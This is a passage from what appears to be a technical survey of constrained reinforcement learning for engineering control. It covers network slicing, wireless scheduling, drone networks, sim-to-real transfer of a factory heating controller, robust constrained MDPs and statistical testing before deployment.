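MPC can also tolerate an imperfect model. Jadhav and Liu cite a study of building control in which simple rules outperformed MPC only when model uncertainty exceeded about 67%. That threshold will differ between plants, but engineers should probably test an approximate model before rejecting it. Lazic and colleagues' server-floor controller needed only a few hours of exploration to fit a usable model, so lacking a physics-based model is not a sufficient reason to choose model-free learning.

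MPC is therefore the better choice when a model predicts the constrained quantities well over the planning horizon and the optimiser can finish before the next decision. It also suits plants whose limits often change, because an engineer can lower a temperature limit from 25 °C to 24 °C without any retraining. Learned policies are more useful when a good simulator is available but too slow to run at every decision, or when there are many on-off choices. For voltage control, a utility with accurate data on its lines and loads should start with optimal power flow. A utility with poor network data has more reason to try a model-free policy, but will find it harder to verify that the policy keeps every node within the voltage limits.

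## Communication networks and control over wireless links

Network engineers can usually model capacity well but delay poorly. A base station's fixed amount of radio spectrum is an explicit limit. The limits on delay and reliability that operators promise customers in SLAs are implicit, because delay and reliability depend on traffic bursts, signal fading and interference. A CMDP can handle both kinds of limit if the engineer allows only actions that fit within the capacity and sets an upper limit on a cost function for delay.

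Large networks also divide control among several systems, which makes delay harder to predict. *Contextual Bandit-Based Decomposition of Network Slice Requirements under Cumulative Resource Budget Constraints* (Kobayashi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) studies a 5G network in which one controller splits the requirements of a customer's request among separate controllers for the radio, transport and core parts of the network. For example, it might split a 10 ms delay limit into 4, 3 and 3 ms. This controller has information about the capacity of each part but not about how the other controllers will meet their targets. If it always sets a very short delay limit for the radio part, that part may fill up, causing the network to reject later requests while the other parts still have room.

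Kobayashi and colleagues' method predicts the revenue and resource use of each possible split, and increases the penalty for using any resource that is running short, much like a Lagrange multiplier. Rejected requests can distort the predictions of resource use because they use no resources. If accepted requests use 10 units on average and the network rejects 80% of them all, the average recorded use is only 2 units. The method therefore fits its resource model only to accepted requests. In simulations of 12 combinations of network layout and bottleneck, it produced more revenue on average than the group's earlier method, which assumed linear relationships. The theoretical guarantee covers a simplified network whose responses do not depend on how much capacity remains.

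### Dividing a cell's capacity

Network slicing runs several virtual networks, each with its own service guarantees, on one physical network. Three types of slice are standard in 5G: broadband for high data rates, ultra-reliable low-latency for uses such as industrial control, and machine-type for large numbers of simple devices. A slicing controller divides the base station's resource blocks (small units of spectrum and time) among the slices.

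Suppose a policy network produces the outputs 2, 1 and 0 for the broadband, low-latency and machine-type slices, and the base station has 100 blocks. A softmax function converts each output $z_i$ into a number of blocks:

$$\text{blocks}_i = 100 \times \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the slices get about 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 blocks, which a scheduler can round to 67, 24 and 9. The total is 100 whatever the network outputs, so even an untrained policy stays within the capacity.

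The softmax does not limit delay. If each block carries one packet per time slot, 24 blocks are enough for 20 arriving packets, but a burst of 40 leaves 16 waiting. A weak signal can also leave packets waiting because each block then carries less data. The policy has to learn from late packets how many blocks a slice needs in each situation.

Correcting one slice's delay can also harm another slice. Raising the low-latency output from 1 to 2 changes the allocation to about 46.8, 46.8 and 6.3 blocks. The machine-type slice loses 30% of its blocks even though its own output has not changed.

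A softmax over the slices also assigns every block, even when leaving some idle would reduce interference in neighbouring cells. The engineer can add another output for idle blocks. If that output is 0 before the softmax, the slices get about 61.0, 22.5 and 8.3 blocks, and 8.3 stay idle.

*QoS Assurance Mechanism for 5G Network Slicing* (Li, 2026) uses normalised shares at two levels. One policy divides radio, bandwidth and computing resources among the slices. A second policy divides each slice's share among its users, so it cannot allocate more than the slice received.

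### From one cell to many

Liu, Ding and Liu applied constrained reinforcement learning to network slicing in 2020, using their barrier method, IPO, for cumulative limits and a projection for per-step limits. In 2021, they and Zhang presented CLARA, which also treats slicing as a CMDP. In *SliceFed* (2026), Mohammadi, Natanzi and colleagues credit CLARA with better compliance, but point out that most early work considered a single cell or a central controller and left out interference between cells.

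SliceFed, published in March 2026, puts a separate learner at each base station. The learner observes its channels, queues, previous allocation and recent performance, then sets each slice's share of the blocks. Its reward is the data delivered, minus penalties for poor service and abrupt changes in allocation. It also has three costs:

- interference above a set budget that the base station causes to users in neighbouring cells;
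- the number of low-latency users whose delay exceeds their limit;
- the amount by which the slices' shares add up to more than 100%.

The last of these is a capacity limit that a softmax would guarantee without any learning.

Each learner uses PPO with a multiplier for each cost. Because every cost has a budget of zero, the multipliers can never fall. A burst of violations early in training therefore raises the penalties permanently and may make the final policy more cautious than necessary.

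Mohammadi and colleagues simulated seven base stations with ten users each and a delay limit of 1 ms. Training lasted 200 rounds of 1,000 slots, each 1 ms long, for a total of 200 seconds of network time. A busy network can collect data quickly, so the main obstacle to learning on it is the harm that violations do to customers.

After training, SliceFed delivered nearly all low-latency packets on time. A rule that divided blocks in proportion to queue lengths missed the deadline for about 40% of them, because it gave the low-latency slice more blocks only after a queue had formed. SliceFed also kept delay violations close to zero when that slice's traffic varied between two and six packets per slot.

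However, dividing the blocks equally also delivered low-latency packets reliably and earned a slightly higher reward than SliceFed. Mohammadi and colleagues object that equal slicing ignores interference, but they compare the controllers only on reward and delay violations. In their formula, interference depends on transmission power and channel conditions. The slicing policy sets neither, so it is unclear how a different allocation would reduce interference. They also compare SliceFed only with equal, queue-based and random allocation, so the results do not show whether it improves on CLARA, CPO or another constrained learner.

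Under SliceFed, the broadband queue grew steadily throughout the test. Mohammadi and colleagues regard making broadband wait as the right priority in a saturated network, because broadband traffic tolerates delay. But a customer with a broadband SLA would eventually notice the delay, and none of the three constraints guarantees the broadband slice a minimum data rate.

### Limits that several controllers share

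Each base station in a multi-agent network learns while its neighbours are also learning. An allocation that used to work may start to cause late packets because a neighbour is transmitting more. The transition probabilities each learner faces therefore change during training, although most convergence proofs assume they are fixed.

Shared limits add a coordination problem. Suppose a user can tolerate 9 units of interference from three neighbouring base stations. Giving each station a budget of 3 is safe but needlessly strict, because it rules out contributions of 1, 5 and 2 units, which total only 8. SliceFed uses separate budgets of this kind.

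Applying the same penalty per unit of interference to every station would let a station with more to gain use more of the total allowance. But if three stations each cause 4 units of interference, the total of 12 exceeds an allowance of 9 by 3, and each station may cut its own interference by 3. The total then falls to 3, leaving most of the allowance unused, and the stations may all increase their transmissions again. Making smaller adjustments, or adjusting one station at a time, would reduce these swings.

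SliceFed's learners also share what they learn through federated averaging. Each station trains on its own data and sends its network weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result. User data and the multipliers stay at the station. Stations with more data count for more in the average. If seven stations collect equal amounts, one that serves a factory contributes only a seventh of the common policy, even if its traffic is unlike that of the other six.

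Averaging policies that each meet a limit can also produce one that violates it. Suppose a tiny neural network outputs the product of its two weights, and an output above 5 causes too much interference. One station learns the weights 1 and 4, and another learns 4 and 1, so each outputs 4. The averaged weights are both 2.5, which gives an output of 6.25. SliceFed penalises differences between each local policy and the common one, which should keep the weights closer together. The paper does not compare it with stations that train separately, so the benefit of averaging is unknown.

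### Jamming a learned slicing policy

Interference can also be deliberate. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) simulated a base station that uses Q-learning to decide which slices to serve. The reward includes a fixed penalty for each broken SLA. Of the 11 available blocks, the broadband slice needs 5, the low-latency slice needs 3 and the machine-type slice needs 1.

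The attacker can jam up to five blocks at a time. It cannot see the learner's data or calculations, but it can watch radio activity and detect the short signals that users send when a transmission fails. A second Q-learning algorithm uses this information to choose which slices to jam. It learned to mostly avoid the broadband slice, which would take all five blocks to jam, and to attack the other two, which take only four blocks together. Those two slices had severe SLA violations, while the effect on broadband was small.

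The low-latency SLA is especially easy to break because the network has to serve at least 95% of the slice's requests in every 20-slot window. The slice makes a request in 40% of slots, or about eight per window. One failure in eight reduces the share served to 87.5%, so a single successful jam can break the SLA for up to 20 slots.

After the attack ended, the violation rates fell and the learner's reward returned to normal. The low-latency and machine-type slices took longer to recover than the broadband slice. Tashman and Cherkaoui conclude that the attack did not permanently damage the policy.

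The base station had enough blocks to serve all three slices at once, so the jamming caused the SLA violations, and a better allocation could not have prevented them. Jamming may do more lasting harm to a learner with an adjustable multiplier. The multiplier would keep rising, as it did when Roy and colleagues tested an impossible limit, and the policy might remain too cautious after the jamming stopped. An operator who detects jamming could pause the multiplier updates until the jamming ends.

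### Checking a schedule before transmission

Below the level of slices, a scheduler decides which devices transmit in each time slot. *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy* (Ibrahim and Nordin, February 2026) combines a PPO scheduler with a safety filter. The filter uses a conflict graph, which links any two devices that would interfere too strongly. If a proposed schedule contains a linked pair, the filter keeps only a subset of devices with no links between them.

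The simulation had 30 devices and four channels, and about 34% of device pairs conflicted. Four devices form six pairs, so if conflicts were independent, four devices chosen at random would have only an 8% chance of being compatible. The filter had to correct the learned policy in nearly every slot.

Ibrahim and Nordin added a second mechanism that limits how often the policy can rely on corrections. The policy starts with a budget of 8, and correcting a schedule with several devices reduces the budget by 4. When the budget is below 6, only one device may transmit, so one such correction triggers this restriction.

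| Controller | Packets served in 1,000 slots |
|---|---|
| PPO without a filter | About 4,000 |
| PPO with the filter | 2,300–2,700 |
| PPO with the filter and correction budget | About 1,000 |

The correction budget cut throughput by more than half and did not make the schedules safer, because the filter alone already allowed only schedules without conflicts. Ibrahim and Nordin deliberately chose a tight budget and expect a looser one to recover some of the lost throughput. The throughput reported for PPO without a filter is probably too high. It equals the maximum of four packets per slot, so it appears to include packets sent in conflicting schedules, and many of those packets would not get through.

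A filter that checks devices only in pairs can also miss the combined interference from several devices. Suppose a signal must be at least 0.8 times as strong as the interference, and the base station receives three devices at equal strength. Ignoring noise, any two pass the check with a ratio of 1, but if all three transmit together, the ratio falls to 0.5 and every transmission fails.

### Drone and emergency networks

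In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), Peng, Wu and colleagues developed Safe-Deep Q-Learning for networks with many discrete choices. The method uses ordinary multipliers for cumulative limits and adds a squared penalty for per-step limits. The squared penalty rises steeply with the size of the violation. With a penalty weight of 100, an excess of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty and an excess of 1 adds 50.

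In the main test, five simulated drones act as flying base stations. Each drone chooses its movement, channels and transmission power to send as much data as possible to the ground. A deterministic base layer keeps the drones at least 30 metres apart and enforces an emergency battery level, so the policy does not have to learn these limits. If an action would break either one, the layer makes the drone hover and reduces its transmission power. The policy learns to keep each drone within its energy budget and to deliver detect-and-avoid messages, which tell other drones where it is.

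The table shows the results of 100 test episodes.

| Method | Separation violations | Detect-and-avoid messages delivered | Data rate to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without constraints | 20% | 54% | 65 Mbit/s |
| PPO with multipliers | 10% | 90% | 65 Mbit/s |
| Safe-Deep Q-Learning with the base layer | 0% | 100% | 50 Mbit/s |

The base layer explains why no separation violations occurred during training, since a version without it had collisions before learning to avoid them. The perfect message delivery is better evidence that the learning algorithm works, because the version without the base layer also reached full reliability, though more slowly. Compliance reduced the data rate by 23%.

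Peng and colleagues also tested the five-drone policy on larger groups without retraining it. Broadcast reliability fell to 84% with six drones and 52% with ten, while the data rate dropped from 39.8 to 3.5 Mbit/s. They attribute the decline to having more drones than the five available channels. Retraining with six drones would show whether a better policy exists or the reliability target can no longer be met. Safe separation was affected much less. With ten drones, the policy proposed unsafe movements with a probability of 0.001, and the base layer blocked them.

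Peng and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that any policy that meets a per-step limit in total across all steps also meets it on average at each step. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since a policy could exceed the limit at one step and make up for it by staying below the limit at another.

The second test is a simulated emergency network in which rubble blocks the direct signal to four rescue teams. A panel of 64 reflecting elements redirects the signal around the rubble. The policy chooses the transmission power and the panel's settings, and aims to use as little power as possible while giving every team an adequate signal. It met the signal requirement in all 100 test episodes but used 48% more power than ordinary Q-learning, which met the requirement in 81% of episodes. With no failures in 100 independent episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as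 3%. The policy always respects the reflecting elements' physical limit because it chooses from a list of eight valid settings.

### When measurements arrive late

Each drone's base layer needs the positions of the other drones. In the simulation, a reserved channel supplies them, but on real drones a lost message would leave the layer checking distances using old positions. A factory controller that receives sensor readings by radio has the same problem.

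Age of information is the time since the sensor generated the newest update that the controller has received. It can be large even when the link's delay is short. If a sensor sends a reading every 100 ms and each takes 2 ms to arrive, the age is 2 ms on arrival and grows to 102 ms just before the next reading arrives.

Old readings are especially dangerous on an unstable plant. Suppose a plant's deviation from its target grows by 20% per step without correction, and random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 enter at every step. The controller can calculate the effect of its own past actions but not of disturbances since the last reading. The standard deviation of the error in its estimate of the current deviation is therefore 1 when the reading is one step old, 3.4 when it is five steps old, and 9.2 when it is ten steps old.

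The tolerable loss rate depends on how fast the plant's deviation grows. If it grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, each lost reading multiplies the existing error variance by $1.2^2 = 1.44$. If losses are independent and have probability $p$, the average variance stays finite only when $1.44p < 1$, which means the link must lose fewer than about 69% of readings. If the deviation doubled at every step, the limit would be 25%.

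Peng and colleagues describe an earlier two-stage method for this kind of system. It minimises transmission power while limiting the probability that the peak age (the age just before a new update arrives) exceeds a threshold. The first stage uses optimisation theory to simplify the problem. In the second, a teacher guides the learner towards actions that satisfy the limit.

For example, suppose a sensor sends a reading every 20 ms with negligible delay, and the peak age may exceed 90 ms at most 1% of the time. The peak age exceeds 90 ms only after four losses in a row. At a loss rate of 31%, the probability of four losses after a successful reading is $0.31^4$, or 0.9%, which is within the limit. If the learner proposed a lower power at which 40% of readings would be lost, the probability would be 2.6%. The teacher could then replace the proposal with the lowest power that meets the limit.

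This kind of teacher needs a formula that links power to the risk of a violation, so the method is only partly model-free. If the formula assumes independent losses, it will underestimate the risk when a passing vehicle or machine blocks the signal for several readings in a row. The constraint, like other chance constraints, ignores how long a violation lasts, although ten consecutive losses could disturb the plant far more than four.

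### Finding safe settings on a 5G testbed

Before a controller optimises a network, the operator can look for the range of settings that meets the SLA. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents a method for finding this range in networks whose base stations run much of their processing on shared servers. The method uses a causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect others. The graph has 220 variables and 367 links, so the method requires considerable knowledge of the network's structure, but not of how strongly the variables affect each other.

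The graph helps avoid misleading patterns in the records. Suppose half of all hours have heavy traffic, and operators allocate extra processing power in 90% of those hours but only 10% of the hours with light traffic. The table gives the share of hours in which the network meets its delay limit.

| Traffic | Normal processing power | Extra processing power |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 95% | 99% |
| Heavy | 60% | 80% |
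| All recorded hours | 91.5% | 81.9% |

Extra processing power helps in both kinds of traffic but appears harmful overall because operators mostly use it when traffic is heavy. If the graph shows that traffic affects both the allocation and the delay, the method can average the results for the two traffic levels with equal weight. The estimates are then 77.5% with normal processing power and 89.5% with extra.

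The method first observes the network to estimate an initial safe region, then expands that region through experiments. At each step, it picks the setting that offers the most information for its cost, among those it already considers safe. A statistical model predicts the probability that a setting meets the specification, and the method accepts the setting only if that probability, minus a margin for uncertainty, is high enough.

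Hammar and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated server system with two settings. It needed about six unsafe experiments to learn the region of safe settings, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian each needed more than 60,000 to converge. The comparison favours the new method, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were minimising resource use within the limit, not mapping every safe setting.

They then tested the method on a 5G testbed with four base stations, after 168 hours of passive monitoring. In one experiment, the method had to find a safe threshold for moving users from a busy cell to a quieter one. The monitoring data covered every possible threshold, and the causal estimates made learning about ten times as efficient as in the same method without them. In another experiment, the method had to find safe processor allocations between 0.3 and 3 cores. The monitoring data covered only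 0.6 to 1.0 cores, and the causal estimates helped little.

In the testbed experiments, a setting counted as safe if it had at least an 80% chance of meeting the specification, and the estimated region needed only 70% confidence. An SLA that allows one late packet in 1,000 would need much stricter values, and therefore more data. The guarantee also holds only if the network's behavior stays constant. When the load on the simulated system changed over time, the number of unsafe experiments rose from 6 to 20.

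Hammar and colleagues did not run CPO or PPO-Lagrangian on the testbed because 60,000 experiments at 15 seconds each would have taken 250 hours. The testbed ran working 5G software on two servers, but software links replaced the radio signals between users and base stations. None of the 2026 studies described here tested a learned controller on real radio equipment. The others used simulation, though Li's included real traffic records from Milan.

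## Moving a trained policy to a real system

A policy trained in a simulator adapts to that simulator, including the ways it differs from the plant. It can therefore meet its budget in every simulated test and exceed it on the plant. Few studies measure the difference. Ullah and colleagues cite a review of learned climate control for buildings in which fewer than a quarter of the studies ran a controller in a real building. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that controlled a factory's heating network, first in simulation and then in reality.

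### One heating network, simulated and real

The network belongs to the ETA Research Factory, a test site in Darmstadt. The network supplies water at 70 °C for production or 55 °C for heating the building. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes only heat. The controller can charge or discharge one storage tank. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the heat producers and the consumers.

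The policy, trained with PPO on simulated weeks, chooses one of three settings every three minutes for each heat and power unit, the boiler and the storage tank, which gives 81 combinations. An action mask kept each heat and power unit running for at least three hours once it had started. The other requirements were weighted penalties in the reward, so the study does not test a CMDP method. However, a cost critic trained in the same simulator would also have learned from the simulator's errors.

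The simulator combined physical models of the equipment with the plant's own control logic. After calibration, its totals over two validation days were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Calibration left several parameters at the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements.

| Measure | Simulation: rule-based | Simulation: learned | Real: rule-based | Real: learned |
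|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean runtime of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Emissions (g CO₂ per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the learned policy cost 18% less than the rule-based controller. On the real network it cost about 4% more, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. Its equipment wear compared better with the rule-based controller's on the real network than in simulation, although Lademann and colleagues list wear among the measures that disappointed in reality. Longer runs mean less wear, and the policy's run lengths were much closer to the rule-based controller's on the real network.

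The simulated test covered 90 days, while each real test covered only three, with different starting temperatures, so the choice of days may explain part of the change. Replaying those three days in the simulator would separate the effect of the days from the effect of moving to the real system. The data published with the experiments should help with this. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* contains both sets of results and 16 months of operating conditions. It also covers an MPC and a controller based on market bidding.

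In both settings, the policy kept the storage tank active all the time, switched often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. This steadied the network but did not exploit changes in the electricity price. Lademann and colleagues attribute the behaviour to missing forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor. The discount factor matters because the policy makes 480 decisions a day, so a saving one day ahead has a weight of only 0.008 at $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 0.62 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

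### Nine obstacles

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) had already listed nine difficulties, including many of these. It expanded on *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

| Challenge | In the heating network |
|---|---|
| Few samples from the live system | Three days of real operation |
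| Delays in sensing, action or reward | Stored heat pays off hours later |
| Many states and actions | 81 combinations, after simplification |
| Constraints | Buffer temperature limits and minimum runtimes |
| Hidden state and change over time | Three sensors per tank, ageing equipment |
| Several or unclear objectives | Cost, supply, efficiency, wear and emissions |
| Fast decisions | Little pressure, at one decision every three minutes |
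| Learning from logs | Left to future work |
| Explainable policies | Behaviour unlike the controller that operators know |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested most of these challenges on simulated robots. Performance fell as they increased the delay in observations or actions up to 20 steps, but delaying the reward usually did little harm until the delay approached 100 steps. Their agents trained with the delay already present, so the results show that delay makes a task harder to learn. A policy trained without delay is likely to do worse on a plant that has it.

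Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues tested that second situation in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020). They trained policies that met a cost limit in simulation, then changed a physical property, such as the length of a pole or a robot's torso, without retraining the policies. As the change grew, the reward fell and the cost rose further above its limit.

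### How the budget gets exceeded

Suppose a policy may let a reactor exceed 95 °C in at most 1% of minutes, and meets this limit in simulation. Several kinds of error can cause it to violate the limit on the real plant.

- Wrong dynamics: the simulator assumes that one unit of heat adds 2 degrees, but it really adds 2.4. Starting from 89 °C, 3 units bring the reactor to 96.2 °C instead of 95 °C.
- Sensor noise: the policy holds the reading at 94 °C. If the true temperature varies around the reading with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, it exceeds 95 °C in 2.3% of minutes.
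- Delay: the policy switches the heater off at 94 °C while the temperature is rising by 2 degrees a minute. If the command takes a minute to arrive, the temperature reaches 96 °C.
- Hidden state: cold water lies between two sensors in a storage tank, so the tank holds less heat than the readings suggest.
- Wear: deposits reduce the maximum cooling from 3 to 2.5 degrees a minute. A reaction that adds 2.8 degrees a minute is now beyond the controller's reach.
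- Changing demand: the policy overheats the reactor in 4% of minutes at high demand and 0.5% otherwise. If high demand grows from 10% to 30% of the time, the overall rate rises from 0.85% to 1.55%.

Some simulator errors make the real plant safer than predicted, but a policy that maximises reward usually uses its whole constraint budget, which leaves no margin for errors that make the plant riskier. An MPC that aims exactly at its limit has the same problem. Training makes this worse because, between two settings with the same reward and the same real risk, it favours the one whose risk the simulator underestimates.

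### Tightened budgets and varied simulators

The simplest remedy is to train with a smaller budget than the real one, as Pan and colleagues did with their safety margins for batch reactors. The existing controller can help set the margin. If it overheats the reactor for 2 minutes per batch in the simulator and 3 minutes on the plant, the simulator underestimates overheating by a third. To stay within 4.8 minutes on the plant, the new policy should aim for 3.2 minutes in simulation. This assumes the same ratio applies to the new policy, which may take the reactor into states where the simulator is less accurate.

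Choosing a new margin normally means retraining the policy. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe budgeted MDPs, in which the policy learns to act under a range of constraint budgets, so an engineer could tighten the budget after seeing the first results from the plant.

Another remedy, domain randomisation, trains one policy in many versions of the simulator, with different values for friction, heat loss or delay. The policy learns actions that work across the range. But the usual constraint limits only the average cost over the versions. If three versions have costs of 0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, the average is 1.0 and the policy meets a budget of 1. On a plant that resembles the third version, the policy would incur more than twice the permitted cost.

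### Robust CMDPs and their price

A robust CMDP requires the policy to meet the limit on every system in a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible systems:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

If the real plant is in the set, the policy's expected cost is within budget, but the policy gives up reward whenever the plant is better than the worst case. In the reactor at 89 °C, a controller designed for a rise of 2 degrees per unit of heat can use 3 units. One designed for 2.4 degrees can use only 2.5 units, and one designed for 3 degrees can use only 2. If output is proportional to heat, the two more cautious controllers produce 17% and 33% less on a plant where the true figure is 2.

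The formula can also be more pessimistic than any real system warrants. It may assume a weak heater for the reward and a strong one for the cost. Most algorithms also let the worst case change at every step, as if the heater could be weak at one step and strong at the next, whichever is worse. This assumption, called rectangularity, keeps the calculation manageable.

Mankowitz and colleagues implemented the idea with three altered simulators. The policy acted in the ordinary simulator, and at each step the altered ones calculated the state that the same action would have produced. The cost critic then learned from whichever of these outcomes had the highest estimated future cost. If the estimates were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5, it used 1.5. The reward critic likewise used the lowest estimated reward.

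The tests covered six simulated tasks, each with nine or ten physical changes that the policies had not seen. With D4PG, a successor to DDPG, robust training cut the average excess over the cost limit from 0.18 to 0.10. The average reward rose from 673 to 734, although this difference was smaller than the reported spread. The remaining excess was about as large as the limits in the tasks that the paper describes in detail, which were 0.1 and 0.115. On a walking robot, however, the robust policies stayed far below the limit and may have given up reward unnecessarily.

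Robustness also weakens the theory behind Lagrangian methods. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and two actions in which the robust problem and its dual have different optimal values. In an ordinary CMDP, a single randomised policy can match the average reward and cost of any mixture of policies. Its action probabilities depend on the plant's transitions, so a policy that matches the mixture on one system may not match it on another.

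A multiplier method may therefore miss the best robust policy, although Ma and colleagues note that the gap does not rule out convergence. Their method avoids multipliers by applying CRPO's switching rule to the worst-case reward and limits. They prove that it converges to a nearly optimal policy under stated conditions, but they tested it only on a grid world and a simulated car on a hill.

### Pessimism where simulators disagree

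A robust CMDP needs a worst-case calculation throughout training. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, keep ordinary domain randomisation and raise the cost of actions whose results are uncertain. They start from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[D_{\xi}(\pi)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is one version of the simulator, $C_{\xi}$ is the cost in that version, and $D_{\xi}$ is the average distance between its predicted next states and the real ones. $L$ measures how strongly future cost depends on the state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 0.1$ per degree and an average error of 0.05 degrees, the second term is 0.495, so even this small error would use up about half of a budget of 1.

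Nobody can measure $D_{\xi}$ without data from the plant, so SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement between simulators.

1. The policy proposes an action in one version of the simulator.
2. Several other versions predict the next state from the same starting point.
3. The algorithm adds up the variance of the predictions over all the state variables, giving $v(s,a)$.
4. It replaces the cost with $c(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism.
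5. Any constrained algorithm then trains on the new cost with the original budget.

If the predicted temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees and $\lambda = 5$, the action receives an extra penalty of 0.2. At a standard deviation of 1 degree, the extra penalty is 5, so the policy learns to avoid such actions unless they are very rewarding. An engineer has to scale the variables first, because expressing a pressure in millibars instead of bars would multiply its variance by a million.

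As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a small race car and a four-legged robot without further learning. Ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. With SPiDR, the car also earned more reward, because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. On the legged robot, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward between simulation and reality. Another robust method, run with its default settings, followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial.

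SPiDR needed about eight simulators in each group and little extra computing time. Its pessimism can still exclude safe actions that are hard to simulate. A penalty that is too small is more dangerous. This can happen if every version of a heating simulator omits the layers of hot and cold water in a tank, because they will all make the same wrong prediction. The guarantee rules this out by assuming that the mismatch is bounded and $\lambda$ is large enough, but an engineer can check these assumptions only with real data. In one simulated driving test where the training simulator omitted some effects, SPiDR was the only method that met the limit.

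### When the system drifts

A set of simulators that covers a new plant may no longer cover it five years later, because heat exchangers foul, operators replace equipment and electricity tariffs change. Lademann and colleagues point out that such changes may require recalibration, more training and another search for good training settings.

A policy can handle some drift without changing its weights. If it observes the last hour of heater settings and temperatures, it can infer that a heater has weakened and compensate. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe adding this history to the state or using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Both methods work only for conditions that resemble those in training.

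Continual learning updates the policy as new data arrive. It can adapt to larger changes, but it brings back the problems of learning on a live plant. A policy updated mostly on summer data may get worse at winter operation, and each update produces an untested policy. It is safer to recalibrate the simulator with recent data, train a candidate there, and keep the old policy running until the candidate passes the tests the old one passed.

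The plant also needs a way to detect the drift. Counting violations is too slow when they are rare. At three batches a day, a policy that fails in 0.1% of batches fails about once in 333 days. If wear doubles the rate, the next failure is still 167 days away on average. Operators can get a warning within days by tracking the simulator's short-range prediction errors, or how close each batch's peak temperature comes to the limit.

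### What a run of clean tests proves

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of independent runs, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 30 clean batches, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%, and after 300 it could still be 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean batches, or 1,000 days at three batches a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 batches. The exact formula is better for very small samples, and gives an upper bound of 26% after ten clean runs.

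The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the policy and plant stay the same. Thirty batches with the same fresh catalyst provide little evidence about how the policy will perform with an old one. Strictly speaking, retraining the policy restarts the count, so a controller that updates itself every month can never accumulate 1,000 days of evidence about one version.

Recording how close each run came to the limit gives more information than counting failures. If peak temperatures average 92 °C with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, a limit of 95 °C is five standard deviations above the mean. But converting that margin into a failure rate requires an assumption about rare events, and temperatures during a fault such as a stuck valve will not follow the pattern of normal batches.

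A simulator can run 3,000 batches quickly, but the resulting bound applies to the plant only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause failures and how often they occur.

### DEPLOY-RL: deploy, reject or abstain

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, use simulation to decide whether a finished policy should go into service. The engineer first writes a deployment contract that specifies how often each level of noise, delay and drift should occur, the highest acceptable failure rate, and which controller takes over if the policy does not qualify. In the experiments, a policy counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios.

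Failure means a score below 0.8, where the score is

$$f = 1 - \big(0.5\,v + 0.3\,\mathrm{CVaR} + 0.2\,t_{\mathrm{rec}}/H\big).$$

The three terms are the violation rate, the tail risk and the share of the run needed for recovery. A policy that violates its limits 20% of the time, with a tail risk and recovery share of 0.1 each, scores 0.85 and passes. That score may be acceptable for limits on product quality, but a pressure limit would need a stricter rule.

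The first stage searches for the boundary between conditions that the policy can handle and those in which it fails. After 50 initial simulations, a Gaussian process predicts the score $\mu(x)$ for each untested condition $x$, with an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The next simulation uses the condition with the highest value of

$$-\,|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma_t\, w(x).$$

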